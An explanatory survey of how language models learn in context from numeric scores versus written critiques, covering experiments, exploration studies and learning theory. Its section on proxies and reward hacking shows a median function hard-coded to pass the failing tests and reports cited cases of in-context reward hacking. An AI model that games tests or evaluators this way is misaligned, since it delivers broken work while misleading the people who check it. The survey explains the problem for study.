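# Numeric scores and written critiques as feedback for language models that learn in context

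## The feedback loop and the kinds of feedback

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a given text, and most users never change them afterwards. The output also depends on the prompt, all the text the model receives before it starts to write. When the prompt contains earlier attempts at a task and feedback on each, the next attempt is often better than the last. A model whose outputs improve in this way, without any change to its weights, is an in-context learner.

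The judge's feedback on an attempt can be a scalar reward, a critique, or a mixture of the two. A scalar reward is a single number, or a bare pass or fail, with no explanation. A critique describes in natural language what is wrong with the attempt and sometimes how to repair it. The choice between them depends partly on which teaches the model in fewer attempts and which reveals more about the judge. The second consideration matters because a model with enough information about how its work is judged may produce work that the judge approves but that fails at the task.

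### One turn of the loop

The generator is the model that produces attempts and receives feedback on them. The evaluator is whatever judges the attempts, such as a second language model, a person, a suite of software tests, or a simulator.

1. The generator receives the task and writes an attempt.
2. The evaluator judges the attempt and returns feedback.
3. A small control program adds the attempt and the feedback to the prompt.
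4. The generator receives the longer prompt and writes a new attempt.

Write *x* for the task, *y*ₜ for attempt number *t*, and *f*ₜ for the feedback on it. The next attempt is then

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

where *M* is the model. *M* has no subscript because it is the same model on every turn, and only the list inside the brackets grows. If someone deletes the list, the improvement goes with it. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, make this persistence the main dividing line between methods: feedback in the prompt redirects a single episode, or a few if the system saves notes, while feedback used in training alters everything the model does later. (Critiques do also serve to train weights, a separate line of work that *More Than a Score* (2026) summarises.)

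The loop in its present form dates from 2023. Two papers that March used text as feedback. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, comment on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divided the work among an actor, an evaluator that returns a score or a pass or fail, and a third component, also a language model, that turns the verdict into a written lesson for the next trial. They called this verbal reinforcement. In September, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced OPRO, a loop whose only feedback is numerical. OPRO gives a model its past solutions with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and asks for a better one. They used it mainly as a prompt optimiser, in which one language model rewrites the instructions of another. In December, Cheng,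 Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, released eight sets of problems, from poem writing to robot control, in which the learner gets feedback in words but does not see the numerical reward. The benchmark includes a taxonomy of language feedback that later theoretical work has used.

These systems differ in how much history they keep. Self-Refine puts every draft and comment back into the prompt. Reflexion usually keeps only one to three lessons, to stay within the length limit of the models of the time. In a regression experiment with OPRO, the prompt held the best 20 solutions so far. Systems can also differ in how much of the evaluation the generator receives. In the programming loop of *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the generator receives the result of one failing test per turn, however many failed.

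### One failed attempt, five kinds of feedback

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list with an odd number of items the median is the middle one in order of size, and for an even number it is the average of the middle two. The generator submits this:

```
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and picks one item from the middle, which is correct only for lists of odd length. The evaluator runs four tests, and the function passes on [5] and [3, 1, 2] but fails on [1, 2] and [4, 1, 3, 2]. Here are five things the evaluator could send back.

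| Kind of feedback | What enters the prompt |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 |
| Location of the first error | The first mistake is in line 3. |
| Suggested correction | Line 3 returns one item even when the list has an even number of items. In that case, average the two middle items. |
| Full solution | `s = sorted(xs); n = len(s); return s[n//2] if n % 2 else (s[n//2 - 1] + s[n//2]) / 2` |
| Execution trace | `median([1, 2])` returned 2, expected 1.5. `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` returned 3, expected 2.5. 2 passed, 2 failed. |

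Many different faults could produce the same score, so the generator has to guess which one it made. Scores in general lose this information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one of a correct but redundant answer and one of a compact answer full of typos, that might both be reduced to a reward of 0.8. The location narrows the search to one line, but the generator still has to work out the fix. Madaan and colleagues prompted their model for comments that are both specific (they point at a phrase or line) and actionable (they propose a change). By that standard, the location is only specific, the suggested correction is both, and the full solution leaves the generator nothing to work out.

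An execution trace is the raw record of a run, consisting of tool calls, error messages, and results for each test case. It belongs to a different family from the other four rows because it contains no diagnosis, so the generator has to infer from two examples that even-length lists are the problem. However, the trace includes two of the evaluator's tests with their answers, which the other rows lack.

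The first four rows follow an ordering in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026). The learner must find a hidden chain of reasoning steps, and the feedback can be a pass or fail on the whole chain, the index of the first wrong step, a correction of that step, or the entire correct chain. In the paper's analysis, each kind of feedback makes learning easier than the one before it.

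In LLF-Bench, Cheng and colleagues classify feedback differently, using a distinction from education research between feedback on current performance, explanation of past behaviour and suggestions for future behaviour. Splitting the last two into positive and negative gives five types: the reward put into words, why a past action was good, why a past action was bad, what to do next, and what to avoid next. Ordinary reinforcement learning is then a special case in which the instruction is to maximise a numerical reward and the feedback reports only that number.

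The two schemes do not match exactly. Xu and colleagues classify the correction of a mistake as an explanation of good past actions, although by LLF-Bench's own definitions, advice on what to do instead looks more like a suggestion for the future. The label itself matters little, but two papers on "explanations" or "suggestions" may not have given their learners the same kind of feedback.

### Who writes the feedback

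The phrase "verbal feedback" covers critiques from an external evaluator, self-critiques that the generator writes about its own attempts, and raw execution traces. Tayal and colleagues describe a coding agent that uses the last two to repair a software fault. It runs the tests, takes the traces and error messages as verbal feedback, criticises its own patch and revises it.

An external critic can bring in information that the generator lacks, such as an answer key, a reference text or a client's taste. A self-critique comes from the same weights as the attempt. If a model wrote a median function that didn't handle even-length lists, its review may well omit them too. Something similar happened with early models on mathematics. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's comment on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and Self-Refine raised its accuracy only from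 74.8% to 75.0%. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gains exceeded five points. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reached the same conclusion about reasoning in that year's models. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself works on general tasks. It did work on some tasks with unusually favourable features, such as answers that split into separately checkable parts.

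Those models are old, and the specific numbers should not carry over to current ones. The structural point probably still applies, because in 2026 Tayal and colleagues still name circularity as the main difficulty of self-critique.

A trace, by contrast, accurately records what happened, but the generator reading it can attribute a failure to the wrong cause. A trace also requires something to run, so most essays and much advice can't produce one.

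Many published comparisons of numbers with text change the source of the feedback along with its form. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested a loop that feeds back only scores against Self-Refine and Reflexion, and described the comparison as essentially one between scalar and verbal feedback. One task was the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The scores came from a separately prompted copy of the model, GPT-4.1, which rated each step of a solution from 0 to 3. Self-Refine used the model's own comments and never received those ratings. In a creative writing task, the scorer had a coherent reference passage to compare against, and Self-Refine did not use that scorer either. If the scores led to better results, the cause could therefore be the numerical format, the step-by-step ratings, or the reference passage.

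Reflexion had access to the score in these experiments, but its text is the generator's own interpretation of that score, so it contains no more outside information than the number. No experiment in the set compares a well-informed critic's explanation with the same critic's number.

Shinn and colleagues' original experiments have a related problem. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the pass or fail signal between trials came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Kamoi and colleagues class this as oracle information, which no real application would have. Any gain over the first attempt therefore comes partly from the answer key and partly from the written lesson.

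*Feedback as an Interface* (2026) isolates the form of feedback in machine translation by changing the wording of an assessment but not its judgement. One model translates a sentence, an evaluator writes an assessment, and another model rewrites the assessment in different styles and levels of detail before the translator receives it. The score, the main issue and the recommendation stay the same across the rewrites. A separate comparison varies the critic.

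### Proxies and reward hacking

An evaluator never applies exactly what its designer wants. It applies a proxy, a measurable standard that stands in for the goal. In the median example the designer wants a function that is right for every list, and the proxy is the share of four tests that pass. An honest repair raises both. But a generator that has received the execution trace could also submit this:

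```
def median(xs):
    if xs == [1, 2]: return 1.5
    if xs == [4, 1, 3, 2]: return 2.5
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The score rises from 0.5 to 1.0, but the function still returns 3 for the list [1, 3], whose median is 2. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy without achieving, or while harming, what the designer wants. The evaluator checks no even-length lists beyond those two, so it has a blind spot, a fault that it fails to penalise. Rewarding an irrelevant feature, such as the length of an essay, would also be a blind spot. A held-out test, whose results never enter the feedback loop, would reveal the failure. The two lines of the trace that make the special cases possible also provide enough information to fix the function properly, whereas a generator with only the score would have to guess the test inputs before it could hard-code them.

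*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, extends the term beyond special-cased tests to exploiting learned reward models, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting any quality that nobody measures. None of this requires bad intent, because optimising against an incomplete measure can by itself leave the unmeasured parts poor.

Researchers first studied reward hacking in training, where each rewarded trick changes the model's weights. In-context reward hacking arises from feedback in the prompt, without changing the weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied it in a loop where one language model served as both author and judge of college application essays. They gave the model and human raters the same rubric, and counted a significant divergence between their scores as reward hacking. Other work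 from the same period used the term for harmful side effects, as when a loop that makes tweets more engaging also makes them more toxic. The distinction matters because the tweets may really have become more engaging, which was the measured goal.

In one case from Chen and colleagues, a model wrote a program that passed every correct test, including 16 hidden ones, but failed two tests that were wrong. After receiving one of those failures as feedback, the model changed the program to satisfy the wrong test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues count this as in-context reward hacking, although the model could not edit the tests and only followed the feedback.

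## How models learn from bare scores

A score measures only how well an attempt did. To improve, the generator has to infer which part of the attempt earned the score and find something better to try. In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Song and colleagues argue that ordinary language models can do this from numbers alone. They call the ability in-context reinforcement learning, after the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward.

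### A prompt full of scored attempts

The method is the usual feedback loop, but the only feedback is numeric scores. The prompt contains the past attempts, the task description and a short instruction. Each attempt has either one score for the whole or a score after each step, and the word "Reward" precedes every number.

Song and colleagues instruct the model to explore on even-numbered rounds, by writing something completely different from every earlier attempt, and to exploit on odd-numbered rounds, by using the earlier attempts to get a higher reward. In another version, the model chooses whether to explore or exploit. They deliberately left out critiques and filters, so that any gain would have to come from the model's own use of the scores.

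In Game of 24, where GPT-4.1 rates its own steps, a step earns 3 if the remaining numbers can surely still make 24, 1 if they probably can, and 0 if they can't. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one attempt went 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10, and scored 3, 3 and 0. The mistake must be in the last step, and multiplying 6 by 4 would have solved the puzzle. Another attempt opened with 10 − 4 = 6, which scored 3, and continued with 13 − 6 = 7, which scored 0. These scores show where the first mistake is, as "The first mistake is in line 3" does in the median example, while a single score for the whole attempt would not.

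### Results against the verbal methods

| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, best return (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Scores, model chooses | 84% | 87 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

In best-of-N, the model makes many independent attempts without feedback and keeps the best. The Game of 24 column covers 100 problems and counts a problem as solved if any of 50 attempts solved it. A separate arithmetic checker judged the answers, and no learner saw its verdicts. The checker did help choose the best answer in best-of-N, so the 49% for that method also counts a problem as solved if any attempt solved it.

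This measure is lenient for every method. The success rate of individual attempts rose and fell as the instructions alternated, so a user who wants one answer needs a way to recognise a good round. Anyone can check the arithmetic in Game of 24, but most writing has no such check.

The creative writing test avoids this problem because the score loop had to submit its 50th passage, however that passage scored. The task was to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. A separate automatic judge, AlpacaEval 2, compared passages in pairs and corrected for length. It preferred the score loop's passage to Reflexion's in 59% of cases, to Self-Refine's in 86% and to best-of-N's in 94%. Over 50 further rounds, the coherence score that the score loop received as feedback kept rising, while Self-Refine's levelled off and then fell. Song and colleagues suspect that Self-Refine's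 growing prompt was the cause.

They also tried other models and problems from AIME and HMMT, two hard mathematics competitions for US high school students. With Qwen3-32B, the score loop solved 33% of the HMMT problems, compared with 23% for Reflexion and 17% for Self-Refine. They describe the advantage as consistent across all settings, but their table shows exceptions. When Qwen3-32B ran in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, the score loop solved 80.0% of the AIME problems and Self-Refine solved 83.3%. On HMMT in the same mode, the score loop tied with Reflexion at 60%. With Microsoft's Phi-4, all three methods tied at 13.3% on HMMT, and Self-Refine did slightly better than the score loop in creative writing.

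Most of these mathematics results are multiples of 3.3 percentage points, which fits a test of 30 problems. The AIME loss is therefore probably a difference of one problem, but so is one of the wins, 46.7% to 43.3% over Self-Refine without thinking mode.

### How far this compares numbers with words

The verbal methods relied on self-critiques, so the Game of 24 and creative writing results don't show whether the form of the feedback or its source made the difference. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulator of school science experiments in which the agent moves between rooms, handles objects and earns points for completing subgoals. It comes closer to a fair test because the simulator calculates the rewards, and both Self-Refine and Reflexion saw an episode's rewards before commenting on it. The lead over Self-Refine on ScienceWorld was only five points.

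Even that gap has other possible causes. The score loop kept the full record of every episode, whereas Self-Refine kept a summary with its comment and Reflexion kept only the comment. The full record includes the simulator's replies to each action, such as a message that the agent's command matched no valid action, so the "scalar" learner in ScienceWorld also had an execution trace. The result shows that scores plus complete records can beat self-written notes, but testing whether numbers beat explanations requires experiments that hold the evaluator fixed.

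### Whether the numbers drive the improvement

A loop that accumulates attempts might improve even without scores, because the past attempts themselves can help the model. Song and colleagues therefore tested altered versions of their loop. It did worse when they set every reward to zero, when they kept only the last three attempts, and when they asked for something different each time without showing any reward. Asking the model to exploit on every round worked about as well as alternating between exploring and exploiting. Setting every reward to zero does more than remove the scores, however, because it labels even good attempts as failures.

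In another test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers came out after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. After 200 rounds the score loop reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion. This looks like good evidence that the model used information from the scores in its answers, though some of the gain could be mild reward hacking. Recall has no penalty for length, so a model can raise it by writing more, and the same metric served as both the reward and the final measure.

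There is also evidence from attention heads, the small components of a model that set how strongly each new word depends on each earlier word. Song and colleagues labelled attempts in the prompt with a random 1 or 10 and measured 2,048 heads in Qwen3-32B. In 597 of them, attention to an attempt varied with its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to high scores and 348 more to low ones. Because the labels were random, the quality of the text can't explain this. The score clearly affects the model's processing, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it to write something better.

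Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, describe how attention could use a score. They prove that an attention layer with suitable weights can carry out the update

*h*′ = *h* + (*η*/*N*) Σ *r*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

where *h* is the internal state from which the model produces its next output, *y*ᵢ is a past output in vector form, *r*ᵢ is its score, *N* is the number of past outputs and *η* sets the size of the step. Each past output pulls the state towards itself, and a higher score makes it pull harder. Under some simplifying conditions this matches REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, except that the prompt does the work of a weight update. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, prove a related result for a one-layer model after a special kind of pretraining. Both proofs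 establish what the architecture can do, and a model trained on ordinary text need not do it.

Kaneko and Baldwin also showed five open models eight outputs with their scores and tested whether each model became more likely to produce the high-scoring ones again. The models did, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74 on reading comprehension and mathematics. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to about zero. That supports their account if they still measured the correlation against the true scores, since a model that followed the displayed scores would have followed the shuffled ones too.

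By October 2026, a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), had presented in-context reinforcement learning as an established ability, largely on the basis of work like this. That same month, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reported the most direct challenge to it in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They ran the same kind of loop on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, with Qwen-3.5-9B as the generator. The prompt showed the true rewards in one condition. In the others, the rewards were flipped so that the best attempt had the worst score, replaced with random values, or left out. The loop beat independent sampling in every condition, and the curves were nearly the same, even with flipped rewards.

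The model mostly imitated past attempts. With no past attempts in the prompt, 16% of its programs matched one of a stored set of ten. When the prompt contained those ten without scores, the share rose to 34%, and copying of bad attempts rose at least as much as copying of good ones. Adding scores shifted copying toward better attempts, but this effect was at most 14% as large as the effect of including the attempt. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the share of copies only from 30.5% to about 27%, and an instruction not to imitate the failures left it at 30%. Position mattered more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3% to 13%.

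This weakens the claim that models optimise a score in context, though not as much as the headline figures suggest. In one experiment, Kwon and colleagues tested 360 pairs of a problem and a model, and true rewards beat independent sampling, random rewards and flipped rewards in only 14. They counted ties as insensitive to reward. If the labels were irrelevant and ties never happened, true rewards would still do best in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or 49. The actual count was much lower, so ties were probably common, perhaps because many problems were too easy to show a difference between the conditions. The averages are also compatible with a real effect. On one programming set, the advantage of true rewards over no rewards was 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.

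The two groups also tested different learners. Kwon and colleagues used open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial ones. In ScienceWorld, their generator mostly failed, with an average return of around −40 in one experiment, on a scale where success earns 100 points and one disastrous move can lose 100. A learner that rarely does well gets few high scores to learn from. Thinking before answering may matter too. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought first, it copied the best attempt in 5.7% of samples and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. It may have used the scores to do this, or it may have identified the right program without them.

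In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical reward with one of four labels, from "failure" to "success". Overall performance was about the same as with numbers, but flipping the labels clearly hurt it, which flipping the numbers had not done. The labels contain less information than the numbers, yet they seem to have influenced the model more.

### Learning from successes but not from failures

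An earlier experiment found that rewards were essential. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave models a stream of customer questions to sort into categories, with 77 categories in one banking dataset. The only feedback after each guess was whether it was right. "Bandit" refers to this setup, in which a learner sees the result of only the option it chose. Song and colleagues have a model retry one problem, but here every question is new, so the model has to learn something it can apply to later questions.

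Models did not learn effectively when the prompt included every past guess and its verdict. They learned much better when the program kept only the correct guesses and added some randomness to make the model try different categories. With a random tenth of its past correct guesses in each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy on held-out banking questions. Almost all of the gain disappeared when Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the rewards. Models also learned categories with meaningless names, such as "label" and a number, though less well. On a set of 150 such categories, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.8% to 27.6%, and it did not improve at all without rewards.

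These findings fit those of Kwon and colleagues better than they first appear to. In the successful versions, the program uses the reward to select what the model reads, so the model has only correct examples to imitate and never has to interpret a bad score. In the version that failed, the model had to separate good examples from bad ones itself. OPRO's practice of keeping the best 20 solutions and listing them from worst to best would also help a model that imitates its examples, since it removes poor ones and puts the best one last.

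Another reason models learn less from failures in this task is that a wrong guess rules out only one category and leaves 76, while a right guess identifies the correct one. A wrong guess is more informative when there are only a few possible answers, and whether one bit per attempt is enough depends on the task. The model must also be able to use the information in a failure, and Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their mistakes to do so.

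### Finding the step that earned the score

When an attempt has many steps, the learner faces the credit assignment problem. *GraphHCA* (2026), a paper on training agents, defines this as deciding how a final outcome should count towards the individual decisions behind it. A final score of 60 out of 100 could equally come from one serious mistake or several small ones.

A transcript from Song and colleagues' ScienceWorld experiment shows the difficulty of learning from scores alone. The task was to make water change its state, for example by boiling it. The agent went to the bathroom (3 points), focused on the water in the toilet (66 points) and then spent most of its remaining moves on a cup, a sink and a stove. Turning on the stove earned 2 points and the rest earned nothing, for a total of 71. In the next attempt, the agent repeated the two valuable opening moves but then tried to turn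 on the stove from the bathroom, which had no stove, and finished with 69. The agent could tell from the rewards which steps were good, but not that it had to be in the kitchen to use the stove, or which of the later moves was the real obstacle.

Rewarding each step makes it easier for a model to tell which steps helped, but someone or something has to score them. In Game of 24, a model can judge whether the three numbers left after the first step can still make 24. But in a long program or an essay, the value of an early decision may become clear only at the end.

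Kwon and colleagues found some evidence that smaller models do little credit assignment even when rewards are available. They shuffled the middle steps of past ScienceWorld episodes, which breaks the link between an action and its result. Prompts with shuffled episodes worked about as well as prompts with intact ones. Prompts containing programs with scrambled lines also worked as well as prompts with the originals, though most of the scrambled programs would not run. But using attempts at a different problem cut the average score on one programming set from 0.25 to 0.12. The model apparently picked up useful elements from the old attempts without tracking which of them had led to which results.

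### Finding something better to try

A score rates only the answer that was tried, so a learner has to explore to find better ones. If it explores too little, it settles for the first decent answer, and if it explores too much, it wastes attempts on options it already has reason to reject. Researchers usually study this problem with a multi-armed bandit, a set of options whose rewards vary around unknown averages. The learner picks one option per turn and tries to collect as much total reward as possible.

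Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested language models in this position in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). According to Monea and colleagues, most of the results were negative, and the one prompting strategy that produced effective learning could not extend beyond such simple problems. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 explored when suitably prompted but struggled when two options had similar chances of giving a reward.

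Newer models do better on the simplest version of the task. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave models three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. They measured regret, which is 0 for a learner that always picks the best option and 1 for one that always picks the worst. When the options had meaningless names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 or 0.16, the same as UCB1, a standard algorithm that gives extra weight to options it has rarely tried. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47. The prompt may account for some of the improvement since 2024, because *Semantic Bandits* used the best one from the earlier work, which supplies each option's average payoff, so the models didn't have to track it themselves.

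The models also did worse when an option's name or general knowledge pointed to the wrong choice. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, even though the payoffs had no noise. The model often kept choosing an option with a favorable name and never discovered that another paid more. Gemini was mostly unaffected by these names, but its regret reached 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task where general knowledge pointed to the wrong item. Each condition had only ten runs, so these values are rough.

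Austin and colleagues also shifted the payoffs below zero, to −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the options stayed the same, so UCB1's ranking of them would not change, but the language models explored much more. They seem to treat a positive number as a sign that things are going well. A scoring scale from −10 to 0 is therefore likely to produce different behaviour from a scale from 0 to 10, even if both rank the attempts identically.

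Models fall further behind simple search programs when good solutions are harder to find. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents three tasks in which mediocre solutions are easier to find than good ones. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many low hills and one tall, narrow peak. For each query, it names a position and receives the height there. A baseline program of a few lines uses 80% of its queries on positions spread across the whole range and the rest on positions near the best one so far. With 36 queries, the baseline reached 94% of the maximum height and GPT-5 reached 85%. With 48 queries, the baseline reached 97% and GPT-5 reached 72%.

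On the other tasks, larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. GPT-5 was the best model at a logic puzzle with hidden rules, but in a search through a branching tree it reached 77% of the maximum after 60 queries, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 95% and the baseline 97%. Reasoning before each move did not reliably help either, and on the hidden curve it lowered GPT-5 mini's result from 85% to 61%. These figures come from one instance of each task, although tests on 50 instances confirmed the general pattern. Stronger models have followed GPT-5, and none of these bandit and search experiments includes a frontier model from the second half of 2026, so it is not known whether the best current models still explore this poorly.

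JafariRaviz and colleagues found two simple remedies. One is to divide the queries among several separate runs and keep the best result. This consistently helped the models, even though the researchers proved that on their tasks it can't beat an ideal single run, since an ideal searcher loses nothing by remembering everything. The other is to periodically replace the history with a summary. Both remedies shorten the list of old attempts in the prompt, which may explain why they work if models tend to copy what is in their prompt, as Kwon and colleagues found.

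## Why an explanation can teach faster than a score

An explanation can state directly what a learner would otherwise have to infer from scores. Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this difference for calculating how much faster a learner can improve with one kind of feedback than with another. The model describes an ideal learner that draws every valid conclusion from the feedback, and a language model may fall well short of that.

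### Actions, hypotheses and the verifier

In every round the learner chooses an action, which in a feedback loop means submitting an attempt. Each action *a* has a reward *r*(*a*) between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. It sees only the feedback *o*, a piece of text. Xu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward that the learner misses by not choosing the best action every time:

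Regret(*T*) = Σ (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*(*a*ₜ))

The sum runs over *T* rounds, and the analysis uses its expected value. Regret stops growing once the learner finds the best action and stays with it.

The learner reasons about hypotheses. A hypothesis *η* describes the task fully enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback that would follow it. For a film recommender, a simple hypothesis might be that the user wants comedies from the 1990s. The learner can determine the reward each hypothesis implies for each action, but it doesn't need to do the same for feedback, since nobody can list all the sentences a critic might write.

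The hypothesis verifier, ℓ(*a*, *o*, *η*), returns 0 if hypothesis *η* is consistent with feedback *o* on action *a*, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner bets on heads. The feedback "match" means the coin came up heads, which rules out a probability of 0. The feedback "miss" means it came up tails, which all three probabilities allow. But if the feedback adds that the coin seems to favour tails, the verifier can rule out 0.5.

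The verifier is part of the learner. It checks whether any feedback so far contradicts a hypothesis, but it can't confirm that the hypothesis is true. It also doesn't judge attempts; the evaluator does that. When the learner is a language model, the verifier is in effect the model's reading of the feedback.

### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by how long uncertainty about the reward can persist despite feedback. An attempt is informative if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on all earlier attempts but predict clearly different rewards for this one. Their measure, the transfer eluder dimension, is the length of the longest possible sequence in which every attempt is informative. It is small when each piece of feedback reveals a lot about the reward, and infinite when the feedback is random text.

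The measure extends the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. The new version requires hypotheses to fit the earlier feedback rather than the earlier rewards, and reflects how much information that feedback gives about the reward.

In symbols, choose a tolerance *ε*. An attempt *a* depends on earlier attempts *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ if every pair of hypotheses *η* and *η*′ that satisfies

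Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(*a*ᵢ, *o*, *η*)] − *m*(*a*ᵢ) ) ≤ *ε*²

also satisfies |*r*(*a*; *η*) − *r*(*a*; *η*′)| ≤ *ε*. The average E is over the feedback that would arrive if *η*′ were true, and *m*(*a*ᵢ) is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. The sum is therefore the extra penalty that *η* collects in a world where *η*′ is true. If the condition fails, *a* is independent of the earlier attempts. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some tolerance of at least *ε*, every attempt is independent of the ones before it.

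### Five steps with ten options each

The clearest example is the hidden chain of *L* reasoning steps, each with *S* options. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last two columns of the table use *S* = 10 and *L* = 5, which gives 100,000 possible chains. The final column comes from simple counting and assumes a learner that never repeats a mistake.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | With *S* = 10, *L* = 5 | Most failures before success |
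|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | *S*^*L* | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Position of the first error | *S* × *L* | 50 | 45 |
| Correction of the first error | *L* | 5 | 5 |
| Full solution | constant | 1 | 1 |

With pass/fail scoring, a failure rules out only the chain of steps that the learner submitted. A failed chain with four correct steps gets the same score as one with none, so the learner can't build on partial success.

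Knowing the position of the first error lets the learner solve the problem one step at a time. If the first error is at step 3, then steps 1 and 2 are right, so the learner keeps them and tries another option at step 3. With ten options per step, the learner fails at most nine times at each step, and the numbers of options to try add up across steps instead of multiplying.

A correction gives the learner the right option for a step, so the learner fails at most once per step, whether the step has ten options or ten thousand. A full solution gives all the steps at once, so the learner only has to copy it.

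Xu and colleagues give a still more extreme case, in which the learner has to guess a string of zeros and ones and the feedback marks each digit as right or wrong. One attempt is enough to work out the whole string, because a wrong digit has only one alternative. If the feedback were only pass or fail, the learner might have to try about a million candidates to find a string of 20 digits.

The feedback in these results does not have to be in words. The position of the first error is a number, and a score that counts the correct steps before it would contain the same information. Even a plain count of all correct steps would let the learner change one step at a time and see whether the count rises or falls, which also takes on the order of *S* × *L* attempts. The exponential gap is therefore between pass-or-fail feedback and any feedback that lets the learner locate the fault. Words become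 necessary further down the table, where the feedback has to describe a better step.

The message can also be short. Identifying one chain among 100,000 takes about 17 bits of information. For a random first attempt, the position of the first error provides about half a bit on average, and pass or fail provides about 0.0002 bits.

### What changes when the learner makes good guesses

The worst case assumes that the learner has no idea which options are plausible. A language model does, and this shrinks the gap. Suppose the model gets each of the five steps right with some fixed probability whenever it tries, and makes a fresh guess each time. With pass or fail it has to redo the whole chain, and with the position of the first error it redoes only the steps from the error onwards. The average number of attempts is then:

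| Chance of getting a step right | Pass or fail | Position of the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 32 | 6 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 46 |

The explanation saves less than one attempt on a task that the model can nearly do already. Its exponential advantage appears only on tasks where the model's first guesses are poor. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the argument of Xu and colleagues, reports a result that fits this. On questions that a trained Qwen2.5-7B kept failing, the word "incorrect" alone led to a correct answer 7% of the time, while a step-by-step critique from GPT-4o did so 55% of the time.

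The calculation also assumes that the model keeps the correct steps unchanged. A model that rewrites the whole solution after each comment loses part of the benefit.

### Contradicting a guess and naming the fault

Many tasks have no fixed order of steps, only a list of requirements that a good answer must meet. Li, Jiang and Li (2026) worked out a similar contrast for this case in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*. In their setup, a user has a few hidden requirements drawn from a larger list of candidates. The learner picks a candidate, makes several attempts that satisfy it, and adopts it if the feedback never contradicts it.

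A learner that can use the feedback only to detect contradictions has to test candidate requirements blindly, and the number it needs to test grows in proportion to the length of the list. If the feedback also identifies requirements that the attempt violated, the number grows in proportion to *K*/*p* regardless of the list's length, where *K* is the number of hidden requirements and *p* is the chance that the learner extracts a missing one from informative feedback. This guarantee requires every false candidate to conflict with the true requirements, as a wrong decade does when the user wants a film from one particular decade.

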